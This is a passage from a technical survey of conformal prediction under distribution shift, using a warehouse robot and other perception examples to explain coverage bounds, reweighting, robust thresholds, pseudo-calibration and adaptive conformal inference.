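This form assumes that the calibration scores are i.i.d. and that the new score is independent of them. The same reasoning works for conformal risk control, where if the loss lies between 0 and B, the expected loss is at most α + B·d.

For the robot that now works only at night, the calibration scores are 90% day scores and 10% night scores, while all the deployment scores are night scores. The distance d is therefore 0.9 times the distance between day scores and night scores. If these two don't overlap, d is 0.9, and the bound guarantees only coverage of at least 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. Coverage can fall to nearly 0 if every night error is larger than every day error, because the threshold then ends up near the largest day error and almost every interval misses at night. In the example, the loss is 45 percentage points, half of what the bound allows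 in the worst case.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a more general version that makes no assumption about the data. Let S be the list of all n + 1 scores, with the new one last, and let Sⁱ be the same list after the new score has traded places with the i-th calibration score. Then

coverage ≥ 1 − α − (1/(n + 1)) · Σᵢ d(S, Sⁱ),

where d is again the total-variation distance and the sum runs over the n calibration examples. If the data are exchangeable, trading places changes nothing, every distance is zero, and the original guarantee returns. With the dusty camera, whose errors always grew, any trade breaks the increasing order. Every distance is then 1, the bound falls below zero, and the true coverage was indeed 0%. A slow drift hidden in noisy errors is much less harmful, because trading two scores may be almost undetectable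 even when shuffling the whole list would be obvious. Barber and colleagues also prove a version that gives some calibration examples more weight than others.

If the scores are independent, each distance in the sum is at most twice the distance between the distributions of the two swapped scores. Because of this factor of two, the general bound can be weaker than the simple one when all the calibration scores come from one distribution. But the general bound also applies when every score comes from a different distribution, as with gradual wear.

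Total-variation distance can greatly exaggerate the loss of coverage. Suppose the calibration errors are always an even number of millimetres, and a firmware update makes every error one millimetre larger. No value occurs both before and after the update, so the distance is 1 and the bound allows coverage to fall to zero. But if no single value makes up more than 1% of the errors, coverage falls by at most one percentage point.

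The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance avoids this problem by comparing only the shares of scores below each possible threshold. Those shares determine coverage, so this distance also bounds the loss, and it is never larger than the total-variation distance. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) extends such a bound to calibration scores with different distributions. In one of its examples, the total-variation bound subtracts 2 from the coverage, so it guarantees nothing, while the paper's tighter bound still allows an interval that reaches 90% coverage as the calibration set grows.

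Both bounds are more useful for explaining a loss of coverage than for predicting one. To compare the score distributions directly, engineers need ground truth for deployment images, and if they have that, they can measure the coverage itself.

### Changes that cost little or nothing

The coverage loss at a given threshold is the share of calibration scores at or below it minus the share of deployment scores at or below it. A shift that moves no scores across the threshold therefore causes no coverage loss, however different the images look. Barber and colleagues note that drift may matter much less if it affects only features that the network does not use. For example, repainting the warehouse walls creates a large distance between old and new images, but the errors stay the same if the network's predictions do not depend on the walls.

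A shift can also raise coverage. Better lamps would make the errors smaller, leaving the 12-centimetre margin wider than necessary. Barber and colleagues show that the same distances limit how far coverage can rise. Without further assumptions, though, the engineers cannot tell in advance whether it will rise or fall.

The same shift can push coverage above its target at one value of α and below it at another. When Shaikewitz and colleagues calibrated on synthetic images for YCB-Video, coverage of single keypoints was above its target at α = 0.1 but well below it at α = 0.4. Coverage therefore has to be checked at each value of α that will be used.

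The size of a shift in the inputs also does not show how much coverage will be lost. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, Lee (2026) calibrated eight classifiers on supply-chain data from February to July 2020 and tested them on data from later in the pandemic. Each classifier predicted a different detail of the orders, such as the payment terms. Coverage fell by 0.1 percentage points for one classifier and by 77.1 for another. Three standard measures of shift gave a warning for all eight, but their readings barely correlated with the losses. These were business records rather than images, but a robot that runs several networks on one camera could have the same problem. For example, a sudden change in lighting might ruin its distance estimates but not its labels.

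### Measured losses at night and in fog

In a small, ongoing project, Taylor and colleagues measured how bad weather affects a detector's guarantee. They used YOLOv8x, a detector trained on COCO, and calibrated its confidence threshold with conformal risk control. The loss was the share of objects in an image that had no matching box above the threshold, and the limit on the expected loss was α = 0.2. They counted a car labelled as a truck as found, because confusing the two is not the same kind of safety problem as missing the object.

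On BDD100K, a threshold calibrated on clear days missed between 28% and 36% of objects at night. On DAWN, a collection of road images in fog, rain, snow and sand, a single threshold calibrated on all four conditions together missed 25.1% of objects in fog, and it exceeded the 20% limit there in 98% of 200 random splits. The DAWN result occurs without any change in the overall mix of weather, so it is an example of the uneven coverage described in the previous section. It becomes a distribution shift for any car that spends its whole journey in fog.

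Separate thresholds for each condition brought the miss rate back within the limit, but the number of false alarms varied widely. On DAWN, the miss rate was 18.8% to 19.4% in every kind of weather, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. At night on BDD100K, meeting the limit produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. The clear-day BDD100K images that Mahin and colleagues used for training have about 13 labelled objects each. If night images have a similar number, reducing the miss rate from 36% to 20% finds about two more objects per image. A planner that had to avoid a hundred false obstacles might not be able to move.

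A stricter limit on the miss rate may be impossible to meet. Between 11% and 18% of objects had no matching box even at the lowest confidence Taylor and colleagues allowed (0.001), so no threshold could bring the miss rate down to 10%. The car must also choose a threshold to suit the weather, and the methods they tried for recognising weather from camera images could not reliably identify fog.

The guarantee for each condition still assumes that calibration and deployment images from that condition are exchangeable. Light mist and dense fog both count as "fog", so a threshold calibrated mostly on mist could fail in dense fog, as the clear-day threshold did at night.

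### Why prediction sets can shrink as the network gets worse

Octadion and colleagues found that a struggling network often does not produce larger prediction sets, which would at least make the robot cautious. They calibrated on clean photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and tested on ImageNet-C, which contains the same kind of photographs with artificial damage at several levels of severity. The target coverage was 90%, and the score was one minus the softmax value. The table gives their results at the highest severity. "Wrong" means that the set contains at least one label but not the true one.

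| Damage | Sets with the true label | Empty sets | Wrong sets | Average labels per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 74.6% | 10.3% | 15.1% | 1.36 |
| Fog | 36.0% | 26.4% | 37.6% | 1.16 |
| Elastic distortion | 26.4% | 16.4% | 57.2% | 1.42 |
| Snow | 26.2% | 34.9% | 38.9% | 1.00 |
| Motion blur | 22.0% | 42.5% | 35.5% | 0.89 |
| Low contrast | 5.3% | 75.7% | 19.0% | 0.32 |

Even at medium severity, coverage in fog was only 63%. The test images were everyday photographs with simulated weather, so the figures don't apply directly to a robot's camera, but the way the prediction sets fail does not depend on what the photographs show.

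This score can produce an empty set when the network is very unsure. In one of Octadion and colleagues' calibrations on clean images, the threshold was 0.966, so a label needed a softmax value of at least 0.034 to enter the set. If the network divides its confidence equally among 25 classes, each gets 0.04 and all 25 enter the set, but if it divides its confidence equally among 40, each gets 0.025 and the set is empty. The set can have at most 29 labels, because 30 softmax values of 0.034 would add up to more than one.

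As with the pose sets, a robot can recognise an empty set but not a non-empty set that omits the true class. Such wrong sets are common, and accounted for 59% of all misses in the strongest fog. They occur when the damage makes the network favour the wrong classes instead of spreading its confidence. Similarly, Lee found that the classifiers that lost the most coverage produced more concentrated probabilities while their accuracy fell.

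Detectors can fail in the same direction. If fog lowers a detector's confidence in real objects below a fixed threshold, their boxes are dropped, and the planner treats more space as free when it should treat less as free.

Adaptive prediction sets tend to grow when the network spreads its confidence over more labels. Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, compared them with the simpler score on three vision-language models, which label an image by matching it to short text descriptions. They calibrated on ImageNet photographs at α = 0.1. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that are especially hard to classify, coverage was between 29% and 45% with the simpler score and between 65% and 82% with adaptive sets. For the model CLIP, the adaptive sets grew from an average of 11.6 labels on the original photographs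 to 15.6 on a newer collection of similar photographs. *Are foundation models for computer vision good conformal predictors?* (2024) also found that adaptive sets kept their coverage best under shift but were larger. The extra labels help protect coverage, but a robot can do little with a list of 15 possible objects.

### A good average with no coverage for some classes

Sharma and Dutta also tested the adaptive sets on ImageNet-Sketch, which replaces photographs with drawings. Average coverage was about 86% for all three models, four points below the target. But between 10% and 12% of the classes had coverage below 70%, and the worst class had 0%. Chance cannot explain this, because with 50 drawings per class, a method with true coverage of 90% in every class would almost never have measured coverage below 70% in any of them. The worst class already had only about 20% coverage on the original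 photographs, so the shift worsened an existing weakness and spread it to more classes.

Average coverage stayed high because of the drawings that the models recognised. The set contained the true class 97% to 99% of the time when the top label was correct, but only 65% to 75% of the time when it was wrong. Coverage therefore fell far more for classes that a model mostly failed to recognise than it did on average.

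Engineers could not have identified these classes from the photographs. A class's coverage on the drawings had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with its accuracy on the drawings, but only 0.06 to 0.19 with its coverage, accuracy or confidence on the photographs. Sharma and Dutta calibrated a separate threshold for each class on photographs. This raised the worst class's coverage on photographs to more than 50% but, for the same reason, hardly changed the share of classes that failed on the drawings. About 55% of classes needed a larger threshold for drawings than for photographs, and engineers could hardly have predicted which ones from the photograph thresholds.

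Even with a coverage target of 99.9%, CLIP's worst class had only 31% coverage on the drawings, although the average prediction set contained 453 of the 1,000 labels.

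## Can calibration be corrected for a shift that is known or bounded?

Engineers often know something about a shift before the robot encounters it. For example, they may know that half of next month's warehouse work will take place at night, or how far a camera mount can slip. They can use this knowledge to reweight the calibration scores to resemble those the robot will encounter. If they can only bound the size of the shift, they can raise the threshold enough to maintain coverage under every distribution within that bound.

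### Reweighting the calibration scores

If half the warehouse robot's images are taken at night, the 12-centimetre threshold covers only 70% of errors, the average of 95% by day and 45% at night. The engineers have 900 day images and 100 night images for calibration, so night images will be five times as common in deployment as in calibration, and each one gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. Each day image gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. These weights are values of the density ratio w(x), which is how many times as often an input x occurs in deployment as in calibration.

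Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, built the weights into split conformal prediction:

1. Compute the weight of every calibration image and of the new image.
2. Divide each weight by the total of all n + 1 weights, which turns the weights into shares.
3. Go through the calibration scores from the smallest upwards, adding their shares. The threshold is the score at which the sum reaches 1 − α. If the sum never gets that far, the threshold is infinite.

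With equal weights, every share is 1/(n + 1) and the threshold is the usual k-th smallest score.

Suppose the 82nd smallest night error is 30 centimetres, and 891 of the day errors are no larger than that. These 891 day errors and the 82 smallest night errors have a total weight of 891 × 0.556 + 82 × 5 = 905. The 1,000 calibration images have a total weight of 1,000, and a new night image adds 5. Since 905/1,005 is just over 90%, the threshold rises from 12 to 30 centimetres.

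The proof changes only at the step that used exchangeability. If we see all n + 1 examples without knowing which one is new, exchangeability makes each equally likely to be the new one. Under covariate shift, the probability that example i is the new one is instead proportional to w(xᵢ), because w(xᵢ) is the ratio of its input's likelihood in deployment to its likelihood in calibration. A night image is therefore nine times as likely as a day image to be the new one. The argument holds only for covariate shift, so no weights can correct for a camera that now points further down.

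Reweighting restores coverage only on average. At 30 centimetres, the intervals cover 99% of day errors and 82% of night errors. The separate thresholds described earlier would cover 90% of each, whatever the schedule. Weights are more useful when a shift, such as a gradual fall in brightness as the lamps age, doesn't divide into a few groups.

### What uneven weights cost

Calibration images carry less information when a few of them are weighted heavily than when all are weighted equally. The effective sample size, a common measure of this loss, is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it is 1,000²/2,778 = 360, so the 1,000 weighted images carry roughly as much information as 360 equally weighted ones. With an effective sample size of 360, the true coverage should vary between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points,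 compared with 0.95 for 1,000 equally weighted images. In this example the standard deviation is nearer 1.9 points, because most of the remaining misses come from the 100 night images.

Including the new image's weight in the total protects against having too few relevant calibration images. Suppose only 4 of 1,000 calibration images show fog, but half the deployment images will. Each foggy image then has a weight of 125, and a new foggy image makes up 125/1,125, or 11%, of the total weight. The calibration images hold only the other 89%, which is less than the 90% required, so the threshold is infinite. This is inconvenient but correct, because four foggy images cannot support a 90% guarantee for a robot that spends half its time in fog.

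The theory requires that calibration could have produced every kind of input that occurs in deployment. With no foggy calibration images, the density ratio for fog is infinite and the theory does not apply. Software that estimates the ratio may still return an ordinary number for a foggy image. The robot would then use a finite threshold based entirely on clear images, and nothing in its output would look wrong.

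### Estimating the weights

The warehouse engineers could calculate their weights from a schedule, but engineers usually have to estimate weights from images, often by training a classifier to distinguish calibration images from deployment images. If the classifier was trained on equal numbers of both and gives an image an 80% chance of coming from deployment, the estimated ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4. At 99% the ratio is 99, and at 99.9% it is 999, so when the classifier is confident, an error of less than one percentage point can change a weight about tenfold.

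Classifiers can usually tell calibration images from deployment images with confidence, because images contain so much irrelevant detail. A scratch on the lens or a new poster on the wall may identify every deployment image. The calibration images then all have weights near zero, even if the distance errors haven't changed. The engineers could instead describe each image by a few features, such as its brightness and the estimated distance. But then the errors must have the same distribution in calibration and deployment for any given values of those features, which is a stronger assumption than covariate shift for whole images.

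Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift*, estimate weights for robot trajectories rather than images. A fixed function first turns each trajectory into a list of p numbers, which serves as its position in a p-dimensional space. The weight is

(distance to the k-th nearest training trajectory / distance to the k-th nearest deployment trajectory)ᵖ.

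A trajectory in a region crowded with deployment examples has a small denominator and so a large weight. The power p makes the estimate sensitive to small errors. In 64 dimensions, a 5% error in the ratio of distances changes the weight by a factor of 23. Wang and colleagues therefore limit the weights to a fixed range. This keeps the weights stable, but they no longer equal the density ratio that the guarantee requires. Wang and colleagues also monitor the effective sample size, which falls when a few examples have most of the total weight.

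It is easier to estimate a few proportions than a ratio for every image. Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, assume that deployment mixes the same groups as calibration in unknown proportions. A classifier estimates each group's share λₖ from unlabelled deployment images. The threshold is the smallest q for which

Σₖ λₖ · mₖ(q) / (nₖ + 1) ≥ 1 − α,

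where nₖ is the number of calibration examples in group k and mₖ(q) is the number of those with scores of q or less. With equal shares for day and night, the formula again gives 30 centimetres, since 0.5 × 891/901 + 0.5 × 82/101 is just over 0.90.

One version of the method estimates the shares separately for each image. Its coverage is guaranteed if the classifier's probabilities are exactly right or meet a weaker condition called multicalibration. Another version averages over a batch of images and needs only the average to be right in every environment the robot may meet. Both versions assume that the groups have not changed. If the classifier's only groups are "day" and "night", it has to divide the probability for a foggy image between them.

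Wrong weights reduce coverage by at most the total-variation distance between the distribution they describe and the true one. If 80% of the images are taken at night instead of the assumed 50%, the 30-centimetre threshold covers 85% of errors. The intervals stay the same width, so the loss can be detected only by comparing them with measured distances.

### One threshold for every nearby distribution

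Engineers who cannot estimate weights may still be willing to limit the size of the shift. Suppose they assume that the deployment scores are within a total-variation distance d of the calibration scores. Coverage can then fall by at most d, so they aim d higher and use the k-th smallest score with

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α + d)⌉.

With 999 calibration errors, α = 0.1 and d = 0.05, the threshold is the 950th smallest error instead of the 900th. If d is α or more, there may be no finite threshold that works, because the assumption allows more than a tenth of the errors to be arbitrarily large.

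The new night schedule exceeds this limit. It reduces coverage at 12 centimetres from 90% to 70%, so d is at least 0.2. The method then returns an infinite margin, although 30 centimetres would be enough. A set of distributions that includes the half-night schedule also includes one in which a fifth of the errors are a kilometre long, and the threshold has to cover both.

*Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) uses a wider family of distances called f-divergences. An f-divergence is the average of f(w) over the calibration distribution, where w is the density ratio and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(w) = ½|w − 1| gives the total-variation distance, while f(w) = (w − 1)² gives the chi-square divergence, which penalises large weights more heavily.

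Suppose a threshold has coverage β under the calibration distribution, and r is the largest divergence allowed. The worst case gives one common weight to all scores below the threshold and another to all scores above it. The lowest possible coverage, g(β), is therefore the smallest z between 0 and 1 for which

β · f(z/β) + (1 − β) · f((1 − z)/(1 − β)) ≤ r.

The engineers need a β for which g(β) is at least 1 − α. For total variation, g(β) is β − r (or zero, if that is negative), which leads back to the formula for k above. For the chi-square divergence it is

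g(β) = β − √(rβ(1 − β)).

The half-night schedule has a chi-square divergence of 0.9 × (0.56 − 1)² + 0.1 × (5 − 1)², or about 1.78. Solving g(β) = 0.9 gives β = 99.5%, so with 999 calibration errors the threshold is the 995th smallest. This threshold is finite, unlike the one for total variation, but it is larger than necessary, since 30 centimetres is enough and covers only 97.3% of the calibration errors. It also depends on the few largest calibration errors. The chi-square divergence is infinite if deployment produces errors of a kind that calibration cannot, so no radius covers a completely new kind of failure.

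### Small changes to every score and large changes to a few

Neither of these distances measures how far the scores move. After the firmware update described earlier, adding one millimetre to the threshold would be enough to restore coverage, even though the total-variation distance can be 1. *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) uses a distance that separates two kinds of change. Any score may move by up to ε, and a share ρ of the scores may move anywhere. The distributions that such changes can produce form a Lévy–Prokhorov ball.

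If a threshold q is in use, the worst case pushes every score up by ε and then moves a share ρ of them from below q to above it. Coverage is therefore at least F(q − ε) − ρ, where F is the cumulative distribution function of the calibration scores. To keep this at 1 − α, the engineers choose

threshold = (1 − α + ρ) quantile of the calibration scores + ε.

Setting ε to zero gives the total-variation formula. With 999 calibration errors, α = 0.1, ε = 3 centimetres and ρ = 0.02, the threshold is the 920th smallest error plus 3 centimetres. This would cover a loose camera mount that adds up to 3 centimetres to any error, together with a bird in front of the lens in one image out of fifty. (The published finite-sample formula is slightly more cautious and uses the 921st.)

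The Wasserstein distance instead measures the average distance the scores move, or the maximum distance in one version. A limit γ on the average movement fits into the same formula, because at most a fraction γ/ε of the scores can move more than ε. If the errors move by 0.2 centimetres on average, at most 4% of them move more than 5 centimetres. The 94% quantile plus 5 centimetres is therefore a valid threshold, as is the 92% quantile plus 10 centimetres. The engineers should choose between these thresholds before looking at the calibration scores.

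*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares choosing a higher quantile of the calibration scores with adding a fixed amount to the original quantile. Choosing a higher quantile has little effect where the scores are crowded and can overshoot where they are sparse. For example, moving from the 900th to the 950th smallest error might add half a centimetre in one warehouse and 40 centimetres in another. Adding a fixed amount avoids this, but the amount that guarantees coverage depends on properties of the unknown distribution.

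Aolaritei and colleagues tested their thresholds on the handwritten digits of MNIST and the photographs of ImageNet. They added random noise to every pixel and replaced 1% to 5% of the test labels with wrong ones. The target coverage was 90%, and they repeated each test on 30 random splits. Standard conformal prediction lost more coverage as the changes grew, while the Lévy–Prokhorov thresholds stayed valid throughout. Chi-square thresholds also stayed valid, but their prediction sets were considerably larger than the Lévy–Prokhorov sets on MNIST and about the same size on ImageNet.

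These shifts suited the method because noise changes every image slightly and a wrong label changes a few scores a lot. The share of wrong labels gave ρ directly. In theory, ε is the size of the noise times the fastest rate at which the score can change with the image. That rate was too large to be useful, so Aolaritei and colleagues multiplied by 2 instead, which worked in all their tests. They also tuned the chi-square radius separately for each shift. The experiments therefore show that good values exist, but not that engineers could find them without deployment labels.

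The same is true of their test on iWildCam, a set of wildlife camera photographs, where the shift came from new camera positions and dates. They tried a grid of values for ε and ρ, and the combinations that gave 90% coverage produced prediction sets of about 7 of the 182 classes. But they needed the true labels of the test photographs to find those combinations, and they could have calibrated on those labels instead.

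### A robot arm and a box that starts one centimetre away

In *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023) applied the total-variation threshold to a simulated Franka robot arm. The arm had to carry a small box to a target, pass near a human inspector on the way, and keep the box below a speed limit while close to the inspector. They wrote these rules in signal temporal logic, a formal language for specifying what must happen and when. The logic also assigns each movement a number that is positive if the movement obeys the rules and larger when it obeys them by a wider margin.

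Partway through the task, a neural network predicts the rest of the movement. The nonconformity score compares the predicted and true values of a number that is positive when the arm obeys the rules. It is the predicted value minus the true one, so it is large when the network predicts too high a value. Subtracting the threshold from the predicted value gives a lower bound on the true one, and if that bound is positive, the arm will obey the rules with probability at least 1 − α.

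Zhao and colleagues calibrated on runs in which each horizontal coordinate of the box's starting position was uniform between 0.40 and 0.60 metres, then tested on runs in which the range was 0.41 to 0.61 metres. They set α = 0.2, used 1,500 calibration runs and 200 test runs, and repeated this 50 times. They estimated a total-variation distance of 0.051 between the calibration and test score distributions, which moves the threshold from the 1,201st smallest calibration score to the 1,278th.

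This was a very small shift, yet it used up a quarter of the permitted miscoverage. With α = 0.05 there would have been no finite threshold. The distance between the two distributions of starting positions is larger still, at 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975. No calculation from the starting position can increase that distance, so engineers who know only how the box might move could use 0.0975 as a safe radius for the scores. (Zhao and colleagues discarded failed grasps, which could change the figure slightly.)

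They also tested a version that makes a separate prediction for each rule at each moment, so engineers can see which rule is in danger of being broken. Its score is the largest scaled error over all 13 future time steps, and the estimated distance was 0.076. An earlier method divided α among the time steps and would have needed a distance below 0.2/13, or about 0.015. Combining many errors into one score matters even more under shift than it did for boxes and keypoints, because each share of a divided α must exceed the full distance.

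This version exceeded its 80% target on the arm. In a simpler test, Zhao and colleagues predicted an aircraft's altitude with more noise in the test runs than in the calibration runs, and estimated the distance between the two distributions at 0.142. Only the enlarged threshold reached 80% when they calibrated the overall rule directly. Both thresholds reached it when they calibrated the individual predictions, because the lower bound was already conservative enough to make up for the shift.

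To check the theory, they estimated the distance for the arm from 800 runs from each distribution, including the one that stands for deployment. They describe the radius as a tuning parameter in practice. A team with 800 deployment runs would do better to calibrate on them directly, since at α = 0.2, 4 runs are enough for a finite threshold and a few hundred give a fairly stable one.

### Generating calibration scores for a new environment

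Large shifts need large radii, so it helps to start from calibration data that are closer to the deployment environment. *When Environments Shift* describes a way to generate such data, assuming that an observable number, such as traffic density, largely determines how the environment behaves. A diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into realistic samples, learns how a motion predictor's errors depend on that number. In deployment, the robot measures the number, generates calibration scores for that value, computes a threshold from them and adds a margin for the difference between generated and real scores.

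The experiment simulates a robot in a corridor with two moving obstacles. Ten environments differ in how far the obstacles drift sideways. The diffusion model's training data came from five of them, and the five in between were kept for testing. The robot watched the obstacles for a short time to measure their average sideways speed, then planned a path that avoided every position in the prediction sets. The sets had a coverage target of 90% for all obstacles and time steps together.

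With one fixed calibration set, the robot often violated its safety distance when it planned only once, at the start. Without an added margin, scores from the diffusion model did not prevent all violations. With the margin, coverage reached its target in all ten environments and safety was nearly perfect. Replanning at every step also reduced collisions, even where coverage was poor, so a low collision rate is weak evidence that the prediction sets were valid.

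The margin matters because generated scores contain no new information about the real environment. Generating more of them makes the threshold more stable but does not correct an error in the model. To set the margin, the researchers used a small set of real scores from each environment. For an environment without any, they propose pooling scores from the most similar known environments. This is reasonable for an environment that falls between ones the model has seen, as in the experiment, but much less so for one outside their range.

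They also tried a margin based on a theoretical bound for diffusion models. The margin formula requires a limit on how far *every* score moves, but the bound limits only the root-mean-square movement, so a few scores could still move a lot. The guarantee therefore needs a further assumption. Planning with generated scores could also be too slow. It took 42 milliseconds per step without them and under half a second with 500 to 1,000 of them, but a step in the simulator lasts only 125 milliseconds.

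### Using deployment images without labels

A robot can record thousands of deployment images in a day, but labelling them takes much longer. Pseudo-calibration uses the network's own predictions as labels. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) analyses when this works for classifiers.

Some methods assume that each class is as common in deployment as in calibration, and that the images of each class change by a limited amount. This differs from covariate shift because the relation between image and label may change. For instance, a noisy 7 may look like a clean 1. Reweighting the calibration scores is then not enough in general.

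The prediction set contains the network's own label with probability at least 1 − α, since the calibration used those labels. It can miss the true label more often only when the network's label is wrong. Coverage is therefore at least 1 − α minus the network's error rate in deployment. That rate is unknown, so Siahkali and colleagues bound it:

coverage ≥ 1 − α − L − Λm.

L is a loss measured on the original labelled images, and it is at least as large as the error rate on those images. Λ is the maximum rate at which the network's score for a class can change with the image, and m is the average distance the images have moved.

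This guarantee is always weaker than 1 − α. A more basic defect is that the method's score is always lowest for the network's own label, which makes the threshold too low. The prediction sets therefore contain at most one label, so coverage cannot exceed the network's accuracy. The average set size is about 1 − α under any shift, so the sets don't grow as the network gets worse.

Siahkali and colleagues therefore replace the network's label with a random one whenever its probabilities are spread over many classes. They use labelled images from before the shift to choose how spread out the probabilities must be. Random labels tend to have high scores, which raises the threshold. This version never has lower coverage than plain pseudo-calibration, but it does not guarantee coverage of 1 − α either.

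They tested it on MNIST and on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which are collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. They altered the appearance of the images and added noise. The table shows coverage for a target of 80%, with the average set size in brackets.

| Images and noise level | Original labelled images | Network's labels | Some random labels | True deployment labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
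| MNIST, 1.6 | 37.2% (0.45) | 51.3% (0.80) | 75.7% (2.65) | 80.4% (3.18) |
| MNIST, 2.0 | 23.9% (0.41) | 33.4% (0.80) | 52.5% (2.27) | 80.3% (5.52) |
| CIFAR-10, 0.9 | 51.5% (0.86) | 49.5% (0.80) | 90.9% (3.84) | 79.8% (2.34) |
| CIFAR-10, 1.5 | 30.0% (0.83) | 29.1% (0.79) | 78.4% (4.84) | 80.0% (5.06) |
| CIFAR-100, 0.3 | 75.4% (4.52) | 42.0% (0.80) | 93.1% (15.23) | 79.6% (5.76) |

Adding random labels improved coverage greatly in every case. But the same procedure, with the same target, gave 52.5% coverage in one case and 93.1% in another, and engineers could not have told these cases apart without labels from deployment. The method also relies on the network having low confidence in its wrong predictions. If the network misclassifies a person as a pallet with high confidence, the method keeps that label, so the error does not raise the threshold.

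Unlabelled images alone are not enough to correct calibration for a shift. Two warehouses could produce identical images even though the true distances are 20 centimetres longer in one, because someone has moved the camera and changed the zoom. Any method that uses only images must return the same intervals for both, so whether those intervals are right depends on an assumption about how images and distances are related.

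### Choosing a radius that can be defended

Each of these corrections replaces the exchangeability assumption with a number or model that someone has to supply. If that number or model is wrong, some protection may remain. For example, if engineers set the total-variation radius to 0.05 and the true distance is 0.15, coverage is still at least 80%, rather than the intended 90%. But they cannot calculate the 80% without knowing the true distance, and the robot keeps labelling its intervals as 90%. They also cannot solve this by choosing a very large radius, because at α = 0.1 a radius of 0.1 already makes every interval infinite.

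Past deployments are a better basis for the radius than a guess. Suppose a company has installed the same robot in 19 warehouses and measured how far the distribution of errors in each one was from the distribution in the calibration data. If the next warehouse is exchangeable with those 19, its distance is no larger than the largest of theirs with probability at least 95%. This is conformal prediction with whole warehouses as the examples. The method requires labelled data from every site, and 19 sites may well produce a radius too large to use. The guarantee also fails if the next warehouse is not exchangeable with the others, for example because it is the only cold store.

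If the robot can obtain some true answers during deployment, even a few at a time, it can adjust the threshold as it works instead of relying on a radius fixed in advance.

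## Can a robot recalibrate itself while it operates?

The usual way to adjust the threshold during operation is to react to each hit and miss. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced the method on which most later work builds. It keeps the target α fixed but uses the 1 − αₜ quantile of the calibration scores as the threshold, where the working rate αₜ changes at every step t. When the true answer arrives, errₜ is 1 if the set missed it and 0 otherwise, and the next working rate is

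αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the working rate by 0.009, which widens the next set. A hit raises it by 0.001, which narrows the next set slightly. Nine hits cancel one miss, so the rate holds steady only when the sets miss a tenth of the time.

In the warehouse, the 12-centimetre interval misses 55% of the true distances at night. The working rate therefore drops at first by an average of 0.0045 per frame, and the interval widens towards the 40 centimetres that the night errors require, without the robot having to detect the darkness.

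### Why the average comes out right

The proof consists of adding up the updates.

1. If the working rate falls below 0, the set contains every possible answer and cannot miss, so the rate rises. If it goes above 1, the set is empty and must miss, so the rate falls. Since one step changes the rate by less than γ, it always stays between −γ and 1 + γ.
2. Add the updates from step 1 to step T. The rates in between cancel, which leaves αₜ₊₁ − α₁ = γ(αT − number of misses), with t = T.
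3. Divide by γT. The average miss rate differs from α by the distance the working rate has travelled, divided by γT.

The rate can travel no further than line 1 allows, so

|average miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

For a robot that starts at α₁ = 0.1 with γ = 0.01, the right side is 91/T. The average is within about 0.09 of the target after 1,000 steps and within about 0.009 after 10,000. If the robot checks every frame at 10 frames per second, 1,000 steps take 100 seconds and 10,000 take just under 17 minutes.

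The bound is tighter for missing too often, which is the error that matters for safety. Excess misses lower the working rate, but it can fall by at most 0.11, from 0.1 to −0.01, so the number of misses can exceed a tenth of the steps by at most 11. After 1,000 steps, the miss rate is therefore at most 11.1%. The larger figure of 91 applies to the opposite error, where the sets are too wide and miss too rarely.

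None of these lines uses probability or assumes exchangeability, so the bound holds for any sequence of errors, including one chosen by an adversary or caused by the robot's own driving.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock market volatility with γ = 0.005. Its coverage over two-year windows differed from 90% by no more than chance would explain. A method with a fixed rate had long periods of poor coverage, for example on shares of the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis.

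### What a correct average allows

A robot could reach 90% coverage without a camera by returning every possible answer nine times out of ten and an empty set the tenth time. Adaptive conformal inference can fall into a similar pattern if a knock to the camera makes every error larger than any calibration error. Once the working rate has fallen to 0, the robot uses the largest calibration error as its margin and misses. The rate drops to −0.009, the next nine intervals are infinite, and the rate returns to 0. As this repeats, the robot misses exactly 10% of the time, but none of its intervals is useful. Gibbs and Candès also recompute the quantile from recent scores, which eventually ends the pattern because the new, larger errors enter the calibration set.

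Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, point out that guaranteeing coverage at every step without assumptions about the data would require infinite prediction sets. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) accordingly describes the guarantee of adaptive conformal inference as a weaker one that holds only on average over the data stream.

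This is a serious weakness for a robot, because later successes do not undo a collision. An eight-hour shift at 10 frames per second has 288,000 frames, so a 10% miss rate allows 28,800 misses. The misses can also cluster. If every interval contains the true value while the robot is in an empty, well-lit aisle, the working rate climbs from 0.1 to about 1 in 90 seconds, and the interval shrinks to the size of the smallest calibration errors. If the robot then turns into a dark aisle, it can miss about 110 times in a row, for 11 seconds, before the rate falls below zero. In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, El Halabi and Brandt (2026) warn that overall coverage can hide such clusters, so they also report coverage over the worst stretch of 100 or 250 consecutive steps.

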